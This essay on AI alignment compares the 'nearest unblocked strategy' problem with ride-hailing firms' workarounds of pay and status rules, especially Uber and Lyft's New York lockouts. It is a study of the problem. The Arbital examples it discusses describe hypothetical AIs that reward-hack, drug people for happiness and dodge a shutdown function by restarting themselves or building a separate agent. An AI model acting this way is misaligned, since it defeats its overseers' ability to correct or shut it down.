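# Labour platforms' workarounds as evidence for the nearest unblocked strategy problem in AI

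## The AI concern and the platform rules

The nearest unblocked strategy problem in AI safety arises when developers forbid a system one harmful action but leave in place the objective that led to it. The system may then turn to the most similar permitted action, which may be about as harmful. Ride-hailing and food delivery companies seem to offer a human parallel. Governments have passed laws to raise the pay of drivers and couriers, or to make companies treat them as employees, and companies have often responded with changes that fit the wording of the laws but keep much of what lawmakers hoped to end. The question is whether these responses are evidence of how AI systems might behave.

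### The problem in plain words

The standard account is Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a wiki-style site that hosted early explanations of AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Its main example is an AI whose objective, the thing it tries to maximise, is human happiness. At first the system organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies with the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, and its option space, the full set of actions it can consider, grows to include giving people heroin. It starts to plan this, but the programmers notice in time and edit the objective to subtract 100 points whenever the AI gives humans heroin. When the system becomes slightly more capable, it plans to give people cocaine. The programmers then add a penalty for every drug on the official schedule of prohibited drugs.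 After the next gain in capability, the system begins to plan research into a new happiness drug that is not on the list.

Each of these penalties is a patch, meaning a restriction that somebody adds to exclude an unwanted behaviour after seeing it. The full story includes several more patches, against machines that deliver heroin, paying humans to deliver it, and persuading people to take it. The system then goes back to the garbage and seems to work well, until it has become too capable for the programmers to edit and finds the option of altering human brains so that they release large amounts of their own opiates.

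The example assumes that the programmers have installed the objective they chose and can read the system's plans, and that until the end the system neither deceives them nor resists their edits. The patches still fail because they leave the pursuit of happiness unchanged, and cocaine and the unlisted drug score well on that measure for the same reasons heroin did. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a later post on the same problem, argues that if a system was already attempting a behaviour, that behaviour probably ranked high by the system's own measure. The argument's main precondition is that the system is searching a domain too complicated for anyone to list every relevant neighbour of the banned option.

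Once the programmers have removed the AI's top-ranked options, the next in the ranking happen to be nearly the same. The AI has no hidden taste for drugging people, and an earlier wording of the entry, which survives on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes the remark that it "is not secretly an evil genie". Similarly, a firm can end up with a near-copy of a banned practice without being hostile to its workers, as long as the ban leaves its objective unchanged.

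The happiness AI is a crude design, and a commenter beneath the Arbital entry doubted that anyone would build one. The commenter thought that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties was "totally doomed", and so hardly worth worrying about. The author thought the real disagreement was over whether advanced AI systems will pick the maximum of anything at all over a rich space of options, and expected that they will. If the author is right, the problem is not limited to the happiness AI. If the commenter is right, the companies described below may be better examples of the problem than any AI system that people actually build.

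### Labour platforms and the two kinds of rule

A labour platform is a company whose app assigns paid tasks, such as rides or deliveries, to workers it usually treats as self-employed. Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the service must run at least partly through electronic means such as an app, be requested by a customer, include organising individuals' paid work as an essential component, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. This definition excludes short-term rental sites and marketplaces for second-hand goods. The automated systems do much of what managers do in other businesses, such as allocating tasks, pricing them and evaluating the work.

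The sector is large, but its exact size is unknown. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 and 435 million worldwide in 2023.

The rules are expensive for platforms because of the self-employed label. Uber's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with US regulators, describes its drivers as "independent providers of ride services". A firm that buys rides from independent providers can pay for the ride but not for the time the driver spends waiting. As a rule, it does not owe them the minimum wage, sick pay or injury insurance that an employer owes. Simet and Bacciarelli report that many gig workers in the EU go without all of these. The costs fall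 on the worker instead, and partly on the public, since the European directive's preamble connects misclassification with losses to the tax base and to social protection systems. The preamble also describes an uneven playing field between businesses that classify their workers correctly and those that do not.

Governments have two main ways of moving some of those costs back. One is a pay rule, a law or regulation that sets minimum pay for platform workers and can leave them self-employed. New York City has had one for Uber and Lyft drivers since February 2019. It counts time spent waiting for a job or driving to a pick-up as working time. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives an example in which drivers have a passenger for only half the time they are logged in, so a trip that would otherwise pay $20 has to pay $40. Idle drivers had cost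 the companies very little, but the rule made them expensive. Uber and Lyft eventually turned to lockouts, temporarily refusing to let drivers log in and accept jobs. The commission judged these lockouts to be "in clear conflict with the intent" of the law.

The other way is a status rule, a law or court test that decides whether a platform worker counts as an employee. The worker's status determines a set of obligations, but the rule sets no rate for a trip. Under the Platform Work Directive, authorities must look first at how the work is done, whatever the contract calls it. Where the facts indicate direction and control by the platform, the law presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise.

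The first uncertainty listed in Uber's annual report for 2025 is the company's ability to defend itself in litigation and government proceedings, including those over its relationship with drivers and couriers. In one such dispute, according to Uber's *Note 14* on legal commitments and contingencies, Switzerland's Federal Tribunal ruled in March 2023 that drivers who had used the app in 2014 were employees for social security purposes. Uber had changed its model by then, but in October 2024 the social security authority decided that the changes were still not enough for drivers to count as independent contractors, and Uber appealed. The revised model could be a workaround or an honest attempt to make drivers independent contractors, depending on what the changes did for drivers, which the note doesn't cover.

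The European status rule is too new to have a record of this kind. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, reports that all but four missed the date. Unions warn that other governments plan to weaken the labour laws they already have. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted an international counterpart, Convention 193 on platform work, which binds only the states that ratify it. Eurofound (2026), the EU's research agency on living and working conditions, notes that the Convention protects platform workers whatever their status. It does not forbid self-employment, but it requires states to determine status from the facts of the day-to-day work and not from written terms alone.

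Companies can work around the two kinds of rule in different ways. A pay rule sets a rate for something a regulator can measure, such as minutes, miles or hours logged in, so a company can keep its business model and change what gets counted. A status rule describes a relationship, and a company can alter the relationship, or how it looks on paper, until the description no longer fits. Both methods use the gap between the letter of the rule, which is what its wording covers, and its purpose, which is what its makers wanted it to achieve. A workaround is an action that is allowed, or arguably allowed, and serves the same end as a forbidden one. Simply paying drivers less than the legal minimum is an open violation and has little to do with the AI problem, in which the system's new plan really does fall outside the ban.

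Lawmakers know about these openings and try to close some of them in the text of the rule. The directive does this by relying on facts over contract wording. Its Article 3 also requires that workers whom a platform engages through an intermediary, such as a subcontractor, have the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly. Some platform workers already had such arrangements when the directive was drafted, and according to the preamble, these often lead to subcontracting chains and blurred responsibilities. In the happiness example, the equivalent patch would forbid the AI from paying someone else to administer the heroin.

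### The comparison between firms and machines

The Arbital entry supports its argument with an example from human conduct. People in business, it says, sometimes expect no legal or social penalty for obeying the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit. When lawmakers outlaw or penalise a profitable strategy, the replacement, according to the entry, is "very often" a similar strategy that falls just outside the law's wording. The entry takes this to show that the theoretical argument holds in practice for at least some agents, namely humans.

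Yet the sentence that introduces these economic actors begins by conceding that "humans obeying the law make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms". The platforms' record is relevant if the appeal to human conduct is sound, because platforms are economic actors with a fairly plain objective, responding to rules whose text and dates are public. But if the concession is sound, that record could be full of workarounds and still be weak evidence of how an AI system would behave. The author does not explain what makes the analogy poor, and offers no case or count to support "very often". The claim also covers only actors who expect to get away with following the letter of the law, which may not include a company that fears a court or its customers.

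*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), one of the later papers to make the comparison, applies it to corporations. It starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to behave in ways that earn a higher score, or reward. A corporation's reward, in this comparison, is profit, and breaking the law can reduce expected profit through fines or closure. Society intends the corporation to maximise profit within the law, but the corporation may instead look for loopholes, for example by employing a large team of lawyers to work on legal tax avoidance, or break the law in ways that nobody can detect. The counterpart in AI is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The paper describes reward hacking as already commonplace. It also compares a corporation that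 tries to influence lawmaking with an AI that seizes control of the mechanism that issues its rewards.

Bengio and colleagues use the analogy to help readers see how reward hacking could arise and lead to harm, and they cite other work as evidence that AI systems do such things. The passage is of limited use here for two reasons. It treats loopholes and undetected lawbreaking as two ways of escaping the same constraint, but only the loophole resembles an AI getting around a patch. It also describes a single move from a law to a way around it, while the nearest unblocked strategy problem concerns a sequence in which somebody patches the rule and a similar behaviour comes back. A little later in the paper, they do tell a story with that sequence, which they call apocryphal. A nail factory with a quota for the number of nails makes masses of tiny useless ones, and when the quota changes to weight,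 it makes huge useless ones. The platform cases, by contrast, really happened, and in New York the regulators' side of the exchange is on the public record, including the percentages.

Three differences between platform companies and AI systems affect how far those cases apply to AI. People plan corporate workarounds, and they generally know what the rule was for. Fines, courts and reputation limit what a company will try. Regulators can repeatedly correct a rule after seeing how companies respond to it.

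## How blocking one option can lead to a similar one

Weighing those differences requires knowing exactly what a company and an AI system are supposed to have in common. In his Arbital entry, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky restates the happiness story in symbols, which fit a company about as well as they fit an AI system.

### The mechanism in symbols

The story runs in rounds, and the letter i stands for the number of the round. Uᵢ is the agent's preferences in round i, in effect a function that gives every option a score. Xᵢ is the option with the highest score among those the agent can find and carry out at that stage. The humans dislike Xᵢ, so they devise a penalty term Pᵢ, meant to exclude the undesirable part of the option space, and add it to the agent's preferences:

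Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is a negative number, such as −100, for every option in the forbidden class and zero for all the others. The agent then chooses a new option, X∗ᵢ, which seems acceptable. When the option space grows, the highest-scoring option under Uᵢ₊₁ becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which closely resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough that Pᵢ doesn't apply to it. The humans then have to write a new penalty, Pᵢ₊₁.

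Uᵢ₊₁ contains all of Uᵢ, so options sharing the features that made Xᵢ score well still earn points for them. The penalty must also be large enough to push Xᵢ below the next option. If Xᵢ scored 250 and the next option 100, a penalty of 100 would leave Xᵢ ahead at 150, and the agent would still choose it. A company in that position pays the fine and keeps the practice, which is an open violation rather than a workaround.

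The wording of a ban can affect which option an agent chooses. In an invented example, an agent has three options, each with a score on the agent's objective and an amount of harm to other people.

| Option | Objective score | Harm | If the ban names A | If the ban covers harm above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | forbidden | forbidden |
| B | 98 | 88 | allowed and chosen | forbidden |
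| C | 60 | 5 | allowed | allowed and chosen |

With no ban, the agent picks option A. If a ban names only A, the agent picks B, which lowers its own payoff by 2 points and the harm to everyone else by 2 points. If the ban instead covers every option with harm above 50, the agent picks C, and harm falls from 90 to 5.

The ban on harm looks far better, but it lowers the agent's score by 40 points, which gives the agent much more to gain from getting round it. Suppose a new option, D, becomes available. It scores 95 and does 85 points of harm, but the people enforcing the ban can detect only 45 of them. D passes the test, so the agent switches to it from C. A rule that aims directly at harm works only as well as the harm can be measured, and it gives the agent more reason to exploit errors in that measurement than a ban on a named practice would. For a company, the lost points are money, and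 it will be worth spending up to that amount on lawyers and engineers who might find an option like D.

### Next best and most similar

The scores explain why the agent picks B after losing A, but not why B should resemble A. The table doesn't specify what the options are, so the next best one need not be the most similar. If A is a deduction from drivers' pay and B is the sale of their personal data, B is almost as harmful but has little in common with A. Another option could be almost identical to A but score only 55 because the one small difference destroys its value, and the agent would ignore it.

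The best remaining option is similar to the banned option A only under fairly specific conditions. Options that share most of A's features must earn most of A's score, the ban must leave some of the high-scoring options around A available, and no unrelated option may score higher than these. Cocaine meets these conditions in the happiness story because it produces happiness in much the same way as heroin. Yudkowsky allows for other outcomes, writing only that the next-best thing "may be" very similar to the first.

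*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning agent trained on a proxy reward, a stand-in for actual cleanliness, that allowed it to cover up dirt instead of removing it. In its final run, the agent covered dirt twice and earned a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0. A second agent, trained with an added constraint against this exploit, never covered any dirt. It earned the same proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4, with two units of dirt left when its 40 steps ran out. Because cleaning could earn as much proxy reward as covering dirt, the agent cleaned when the exploit was blocked. However, the tiny simulated world probably offered few other ways to fake the job, so the result may be weak evidence about settings that offer many.

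Similarity can also come from the way an agent searches. Yudkowsky imagines a very early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that move, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons, with no benefit to itself. A company has a more sensible reason to stay close to its old practice. It already has an app, drivers and contracts, and small changes to these cost less than a new business. A corporate workaround may therefore resemble the old practice mainly because change is expensive. An AI system that can easily draw up a completely new plan would not have the same reason to stay close to its old one.

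When a blocked option's harm comes from the same feature that made it score well, the harm carries over to similar options. Unpaid waiting time is a clear case. The company saves the money that the driver loses, so any substitute that preserves the saving is likely to preserve the loss. Where the harm is a side effect, a similar option might avoid it altogether.

### The three preconditions

Yudkowsky does not claim that every ban leads to this. He lists three preconditions, and each of them can fail.

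Blocking one option can lead to a similar one only if the agent chooses options for what they achieve, or at least runs a search in which a similar option can meet the criterion that favoured the blocked one. If X leads to a goal and somebody blocks X, a similar option may lead there too. A system that only repeats a fixed routine would stop when the routine became impossible. Companies clearly meet this condition most of the time.

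The domain also has to be rich. The wiki entry *rich domain* defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence when it is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and when its known mechanics do not let them easily rule out particular events. Noughts and crosses, as a purely logical game, is not rich. If an agent's objective forbids it to play in the centre square, anybody can check the other eight and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre. Nobody can do this with drugs, because some other chemical or trick will probably have much the same effect as heroin.

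Logical chess is harder to search than noughts and crosses, but its moves are still fixed. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists things a player could do in a chess game between real people: bribe the opponent with candy, switch the pieces when the opponent isn't looking, or sabotage the cameras to make the opponent appear to have cheated. By the same reasoning, even noughts and crosses becomes rich when people play it across a real table. Ride-hailing is rich in this sense too. Anyone writing a rule about drivers' pay has to account for software, contracts, shift patterns and city traffic, most of which the company knows better than the regulator does.

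The last precondition is that humans lack an exact specification of what they value. Chess players cannot reliably identify winning moves, yet nobody has to keep patching a chess program, because it has an exact definition of checkmate and can evaluate every line of play against it. Nobody has such a definition for human welfare. Yudkowsky compares the problem to "poisonous", which is a single word to a person but covers an extremely complicated region when described in terms of molecules. "Do X, but not the weird, low-value kind of X" seems simple to people for the same reason. The instruction would work for an agent that already had the full human concept of low value, but Yudkowsky expects a few patches or a set of labelled examples to fall well short of supplying that concept.

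This condition applies even to a pay rule, although a minimum rate is a number. Lawmakers set the rate to improve drivers' lives, but the rate covers only part of that goal. New York's rule sets minimum pay for the time drivers are logged in, and platforms can reduce that time by locking drivers out.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should use only categories of strategy that people have actively approved, rather than any strategy that isn't on a list of prohibitions. In the table, this would mean approving only C, so that D could never displace it. But the agent would also lose every good option that nobody had thought to approve. By contrast, the law mostly lets companies do whatever it does not forbid, although a licence that lists permitted practices comes close to his proposal.

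### Problems that survive patching

Arbital's *Patch resistance* names this kind of difficulty. A problem is patch-resistant if most simple solutions only make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable, and the term covers two ways that patches can fail.

One example involves staying switched on, which helps with almost any goal. Programmers write a shutdown function into an AI, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more of its objective while running. They add a penalty for deleting the function or preventing it from operating. The AI then writes another function that restarts it after the shutdown completes, which technically doesn't prevent the shutdown function from operating. When the programmers penalise continuing to operate after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent to pursue its objective while the AI itself is off. The programmers know exactly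 what they want throughout, but they fail because their penalties don't remove the AI's reason for staying active.

In the other, the programmers start with the wrong concept. They want an AI to do good, notice that good outcomes go with smiling, and build it to increase smiling. It proposes to pin people's lips into smiles. They redirect it towards the brain states that usually produce smiles, and it makes much the same series of proposals as the happiness AI, from heroin to the body's own opiates. Each correction replaces one simple target with another, and pushing a simple target to its extreme hardly ever produces what people had in mind.

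Pay rules and status rules seem to differ in roughly this way. A platform has a reason to keep labour costs down whatever else it is doing, and a pay rule pushes against that reason without removing it, much as the programmers' penalties do with the shutdown button. A status rule also requires lawmakers to say what an employee is, and their description, like a description of happiness, can miss what they care about. The match is loose, since platforms want to save money under both kinds of rule.

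The same entry uses an example from the history of AI to show how patching can end. Both burglars and earthquakes set off alarms, so an alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers working in formal logic tried to write rules for inferences like this and needed more and more special cases. Causal models, which represent how events bring one another about, later handled these inferences compactly. The special cases had multiplied because the rules did not match the structure of the problem. Human values may have no such compact structure, in which case patches would keep failing.

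The entry also warns that patches that make a system behave at one level of capability are likely to break at a much higher one, so a system that seems fixed today is weak evidence about how its successors will behave. A system's options grow as it becomes more capable, and companies may gain new options more gradually than AI systems do.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

An obvious response is to have the AI work out what the patches have in common. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a cleaning robot that rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners add the patch "don't break any white vases", and the robot then breaks a blue one. They forbid blue vases, then red ones, and so on. The robot would do better to infer from these patches that it should not break vases at all.

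Armstrong hoped that an AI could generalise well beyond vases. From patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey orders from a drunk human", it might infer that it should not imprison small children. He left open whether examples could ever be enough for that, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate the humans instead. One commenter on the post thought that trained neural networks might generalise in the right way by default, since they tend to find simple explanations first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another pointed out that this could fail if people reward the AI by pressing a button. The simplest explanation of the reward is then that it comes from the button, and an AI that learned this would try to get the button pressed. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with his post.

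Armstrong (2019) gives a more careful version of the problem in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Armstrong uses U for what humans really want, which differs from Yudkowsky's use. W is their best attempt to write it down, and the AI gets the objective V = W + Δ, where Δ represents how far W may fall short. The AI then treats a patch as information about the kind of thing its makers dislike, and takes into account that they are bad at listing such things.

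His example is a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag, losing 1 point per turn. With only that objective, it takes a disastrous route. With a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which also turn out to matter. Suppose the robot instead learns from examples that people value about one in six objects, each a tenth as much as a baby. Each unknown object it crosses then has an expected penalty of 10 × 1/6, or about 1.7 points. The best route takes nine turns and crosses two such objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

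People may also be wrong about their own uncertainty. In a further version of the example, they first say they value one object in twelve, raise this to one in nine after some breakages, and stop at one in six, though in hindsight they would value one in three. The robot notices the pattern of underestimates and moves straight to one in three. It now expects to lose 3.3 points for each unknown object it crosses, so it accepts a longer route that crosses only one. The failed patches make this robot more cautious, whereas the agent in Yudkowsky's story doesn't learn from them.

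Armstrong thinks this can work for an AI but not for a company's manager. In the usual case of Goodhart's law, a principal hires an agent, and both know roughly what the principal wants. The principal cannot measure it well, so it rewards something measurable, such as the share price. The agent has its own aims, and a more complicated target would only give it more opportunities to misbehave. With an AI, the difficulty is in defining the goal, and the AI itself is aiming at V, so its designers can put their doubts into V. By this reasoning, a platform already knows the general rule behind the patches but doesn't follow it because it has no strong reason to, so teaching it the purpose of the law would not help much.

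Armstrong acknowledged that the proposal was far from finished when Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, questioned it. Dai pointed out that an AI whose uncertainty never resolves could waste enormous resources on values that people might have but don't. Avoiding this would require the ability to shut the AI down or change its objective, and Dai suspected that its safety would then depend mostly on that ability. Armstrong replied that he aimed to prevent disastrous optimisation, that some loss was acceptable, and that other work would be needed to recover people's actual values.

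### The objection that nobody would build it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called the happiness design "totally doomed" in a comment, to which Yudkowsky replied. Christiano did not dispute that patches fail. He took the entry as an argument against designs in which an AI pursues an explicit, directly defined goal, and he expected reasonable people to work on designs that were sound or at least failed for subtler reasons. He argued that if a goal cannot be defined explicitly, the system should not maximise an explicit definition of it.

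Christiano's alternative was an agent that takes the actions its human overseer would approve of. In an example from a parallel discussion on Arbital, a user tells such an AI to paint all the cars pink, and the AI treats this as evidence about which individual steps the user would endorse. The AI then has to learn from the user's judgement which side effects and methods to avoid, just as it learns everything else. Christiano thought experiments could settle how hard this learning would be.

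Yudkowsky bet that an approval-seeking agent would also turn out to be a maximiser once somebody worked out its architecture in detail. He worried that the disagreement could not be tested in time. A small system might seem to learn a concept perfectly because its test problems were just like its training problems, which would show little about how a far more capable system would behave in unfamiliar situations. He was willing for researchers to try both approaches in parallel. He also promised to note in his entry that the problem arises from maximising over a rich domain where nobody can specify values precisely, which is close to the current three preconditions.

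Recent research bears on Christiano's prediction about what people would build. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose patches that reduce an AI's reward where users or automated checkers have found unwanted behaviour. They describe this as a soft correction, not a formal safety barrier, and it is attractive partly because nobody has to write a complete replacement for the reward. Researchers are therefore still proposing versions of "maximise X except Y", although X in this system is a reward learned from data and not a one-line definition of happiness. Correcting rewards after the fact is not unusual either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the scoring is flawed and cases where the training environment leaves a gap, and gives the general remedies as revising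 the reward or fixing the environment.

Other work is closer to what Christiano had in mind, because it uses human preferences to repair a faulty objective instead of listing exceptions to it. In one test in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the researchers removed the part of a simulated traffic controller's reward that favoured higher vehicle speeds, which was the main measure of traffic flow. One round of asking for preferences was enough to repair the reward. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the original reward and what they had removed from it, so they could check the result, whereas lawmakers and the designers of a general-purpose AI have no original to check against.

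Christiano was probably right that a careful developer would not build the happiness AI, and Yudkowsky was probably right that people would keep adding exceptions to objectives they could not fully state. Only experiments on current systems can show whether such exceptions fail in them. Christiano's objection hardly applies to companies, because nobody designed a platform's pursuit of profit to be safe and lawmakers cannot replace it with a better objective. Lawmakers can only ban practices or make them more expensive.

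### Five tests for a platform case

A company may respond to a new law in a way its critics dislike without following the mechanism Yudkowsky describes. His symbols suggest five things to check.

1. The company's objective is unchanged. Uᵢ has to carry over into Uᵢ₊₁, so the company should still be after the same thing, usually profit or growth, with the rule as an added cost or limit. Nearly every company passes, and passing therefore shows little. A platform that became a drivers' cooperative would fail.
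2. The response does the blocked option's job. If the banned practice kept idle time off the payroll, the response should keep most of it off as well. Ideally this is a figure, like the 98 points out of 100 that B retains in the table. A company that raises its prices to pay for compliance has responded to the rule without replacing the practice.
3. The response lies just outside the wording of the rule. Plain breach does not count, and neither does leaving the city, which is legal but nowhere near the old practice. Courts sometimes take years to decide what the wording covers, so the answer in a given case may change.
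4. The behaviour recurs after a patch. The regulator closes the workaround, and the company moves to another one close to it. This takes at least two rounds, and a single clever response to a single law cannot show it.
5. The behaviour recurs when new options appear. The rule stays as it was, the company acquires a new tool or legal form, and a near-copy of the old practice becomes possible and soon follows. In Yudkowsky's story this is how the trouble returns each time, after a period in which the patch seemed to have worked.

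A response that meets the conditions on objective, function and wording is a familiar kind of workaround. If it also meets the conditions on recurrence, it is relevant to the nearest unblocked strategy problem in AI. Those conditions are harder to check, because regulators often introduce new rules at about the same time as companies adopt new technology.

A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* recalled Eurisko, an old AI program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back a certain tonnage as fuel tenders, away from the fighting. Eurisko's designs used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly allowed this, though players had hardly ever done it. The tournament directors changed the rules so that, from 1982, ships could no longer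 swap places so quickly. According to Lenat, the change created more loopholes than it removed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

After the patch, a similar tactic appeared. Both tactics were legal and dealt with damaged ships, and the objective stayed the same throughout. But the patch also created new options, so it is unclear whether the new tactic was already available or became possible only under the new rules. Regulators who rewrite a pay formula may likewise create new options for platforms. The case shows that the pattern can occur in a machine, although this was a game in which the objective was to win and the only victims were other players.

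None of the five tests measures harm to workers. A response could pass all of them and leave drivers better off than before, so calling the result harmful requires a separate check on pay and hours.

### Two limits on inference

Even a case that passes every test supports only a limited conclusion, partly because workarounds get more publicity than compliance. Getting round a law leads to lawsuits, union statements and news stories, while a company that pays the new rate and changes nothing else attracts little attention. Suppose, for illustration, that governments pass 100 rules, and companies work around 30 and comply with 70. If reporters cover 24 of the workarounds and 4 of the cases of compliance, then 24 of the 28 published cases, or 86%, are workarounds, although the true share is 30%. Yudkowsky's "very often" may rest on a similarly skewed sample.

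The same bias affects the evidence on recurrence. Regulators mostly amend a rule when something has gone wrong, so a history of repeated amendments will almost inevitably show repeated problems. A sounder method would list every rule adopted in a given set of places and years and record what happened after each one, including any cases where nothing happened.

The evidence is also limited because ordinary economics predicts workarounds among platforms whether or not AI systems would behave in the same way. When the law changes, a company that maximises profit within the law will choose the most profitable option that remains legal. Finding these workarounds can therefore do little to settle the question about AI.

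Some made-up numbers show how little it may do. Suppose someone begins 50% confident in the hypothesis that AI systems tend to move to near neighbours of whatever their developers block. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of finding that platforms do this too is 0.9, because the pattern would then be common to many kinds of optimiser. If it is false, the chance is still 0.7, because of the ordinary economic reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

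(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%

The platform record raises this person's confidence in the hypothesis only from 50% to about 56%, because the workarounds would not be very surprising even if the hypothesis were false. If their probability in that case were 0.1 instead of 0.7, the same record would raise the person's confidence to 90%.

Ten independent cases, each with these likelihoods, would raise the probability above 92%. But the platform cases are not independent, because companies' pursuit of profit explains them all. Once someone has seen a few platforms behave this way and concluded that the cause is economic, another platform gives them almost no new evidence about AI.

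With the same numbers, the opposite finding would be more informative. Finding that platforms mostly comply without workarounds would have a likelihood of 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false, so it would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 25%. Unreported cases of compliance could therefore change a person's mind the most.

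## New York's driver pay formula and the lockouts

Uber and Lyft's response to New York City's pay rule is a good case for these tests because the formula is public and both the city and the companies have explained their conduct in writing.

### How the formula pays for waiting

The formula starts from two base rates, one per mile and one per minute, which apply only while a passenger is in the car. The per-mile rate covers a typical driver's costs, such as buying, insuring and maintaining the car. To pay drivers for the time they spend without a passenger, the formula divides both rates by the utilization rate, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend carrying passengers. The utilization rate is an average for Uber and Lyft together, so a driver's pay for a trip does not depend on how long that driver waited for it.

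Until August 2025, the divisor was either 58% or the actual utilization rate. Each January the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates the companies, calculated the rate for the previous calendar year. If it was at least 53%, the formula divided by 58%. Otherwise, for a year from 1 March, it divided by the actual rate.

In an invented example, drivers log in for 2 million hours and carry passengers for 1.04 million of them. The companies then lock drivers out for 40,000 hours that the drivers would have spent waiting, and still serve the same passengers.

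| | Logged-in hours | Actual rate | Divisor | Pay for a trip with a $20 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockouts | 2,000,000 | 52.0% | 52.0% | $38.46 |
| 40,000 idle hours removed | 1,960,000 | 53.1% | 58.0% | $34.48 |
| Same removal, if the actual rate always applied | 1,960,000 | 53.1% | 53.1% | $37.69 |

Removing 2% of logged-in time cuts the pay for each trip by 10%, or $3.98. Of that, 77 cents comes from the higher measured rate. The other $3.21 comes from crossing the 53% line, which gives the companies the 58% divisor. If the average trip lasts half an hour, 1.04 million passenger hours make up 2.08 million trips, and the same number of trips the following year costs the companies about $8.3 million less. They save more than $200 for each idle hour they removed.

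The city had intended the gap between 53% and 58% to prevent lockouts. The *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* (2025) told the City Council that the extra points gave companies room for minor fluctuations. This worked when the actual rate was well above 53%, because the companies gained nothing by raising it further. Near 53%, the same five points became a large reward for a small increase, and in 2024 the rate began to fall below 53%.

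The gap also meant that drivers were never fully paid for waiting. With an actual rate of 53% and a divisor of 58%, the formula covered about 91% of their logged-in time. City Limits reported that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' group, blamed a 2023 change to the formula for an average pay cut of $5,000 a year.

### What the city expected and what the companies did

Besides raising pay, the commission expected the formula to lead companies to put fewer idle drivers on the road, which would reduce congestion, and it added a bonus for shared rides (Fortune, 2018). The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich, who assessed the policy for the city in 2018, wrote that companies could keep drivers busier by admitting fewer new drivers, lining up the next ride before the current one ended, or promoting shared rides. The commission regarded limits on new drivers as the main intended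 outcome.

At first Uber and Lyft did roughly what the city wanted. The journalist Hawkins reported in April 2019 that both had stopped accepting new drivers in New York. Lyft challenged the formula in court and lost. From 16 August 2019, Uber required its drivers to reserve their hours a week ahead. It announced this in a notice, *Important changes to driving in New York City*, which linked the change to the city's "utilization score". Drivers with the most rides and the best ratings could book first. If the next hour was full, the app took drivers who had not reserved it offline once they finished any current trip. The notice also encouraged drivers who wanted flexibility to contact their elected officials.

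The commission counts 2019 as the first year of lockouts. It says the companies then kept recruiting for many years without enough trips for the new drivers. Shared rides fell by about 95% from February 2019. The pay rule can't explain the whole decline, because both companies suspended shared rides in 2020 due to the pandemic, but the bonus failed to make them popular again.

Lockouts returned in May 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024). Uber began logging drivers off mid-shift, and Lyft soon did the same. Uber said it limited access when demand was low. Bloomberg collected reports from more than 800 drivers through a WhatsApp tipline and interviewed 118 of them. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*, lockouts happened at practically every hour of the week, sometimes in hours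 when Uber had told drivers they could work. Hundreds took place near surge zones, where passengers outnumber available drivers. Because drivers chose whether to send reports, the data cannot show what share of lockouts came at busy times, but they do show that some happened when demand was not low.

The industry-wide average gave each company a reason to copy the other's lockouts. Drivers whom Uber locked out could log in to Lyft, where they added idle hours and lowered Lyft's own rate. In a deal that the city announced on 31 July 2024, Uber agreed to phase out lockouts by Labor Day, in early September, provided that Lyft kept its annual rate at 50% or more, as TipRanks reported. Both companies agreed to stop admitting new drivers for a time. *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (Khafagy, 2024) reports that Uber locked out a driver in Queens again the day after Labor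 Day. Uber stopped later that month. Lyft was still locking drivers out in December, according to *Uber and Lyft found a loophole in a driver pay law* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in West Hawaii Today.

### What the lockouts cost drivers

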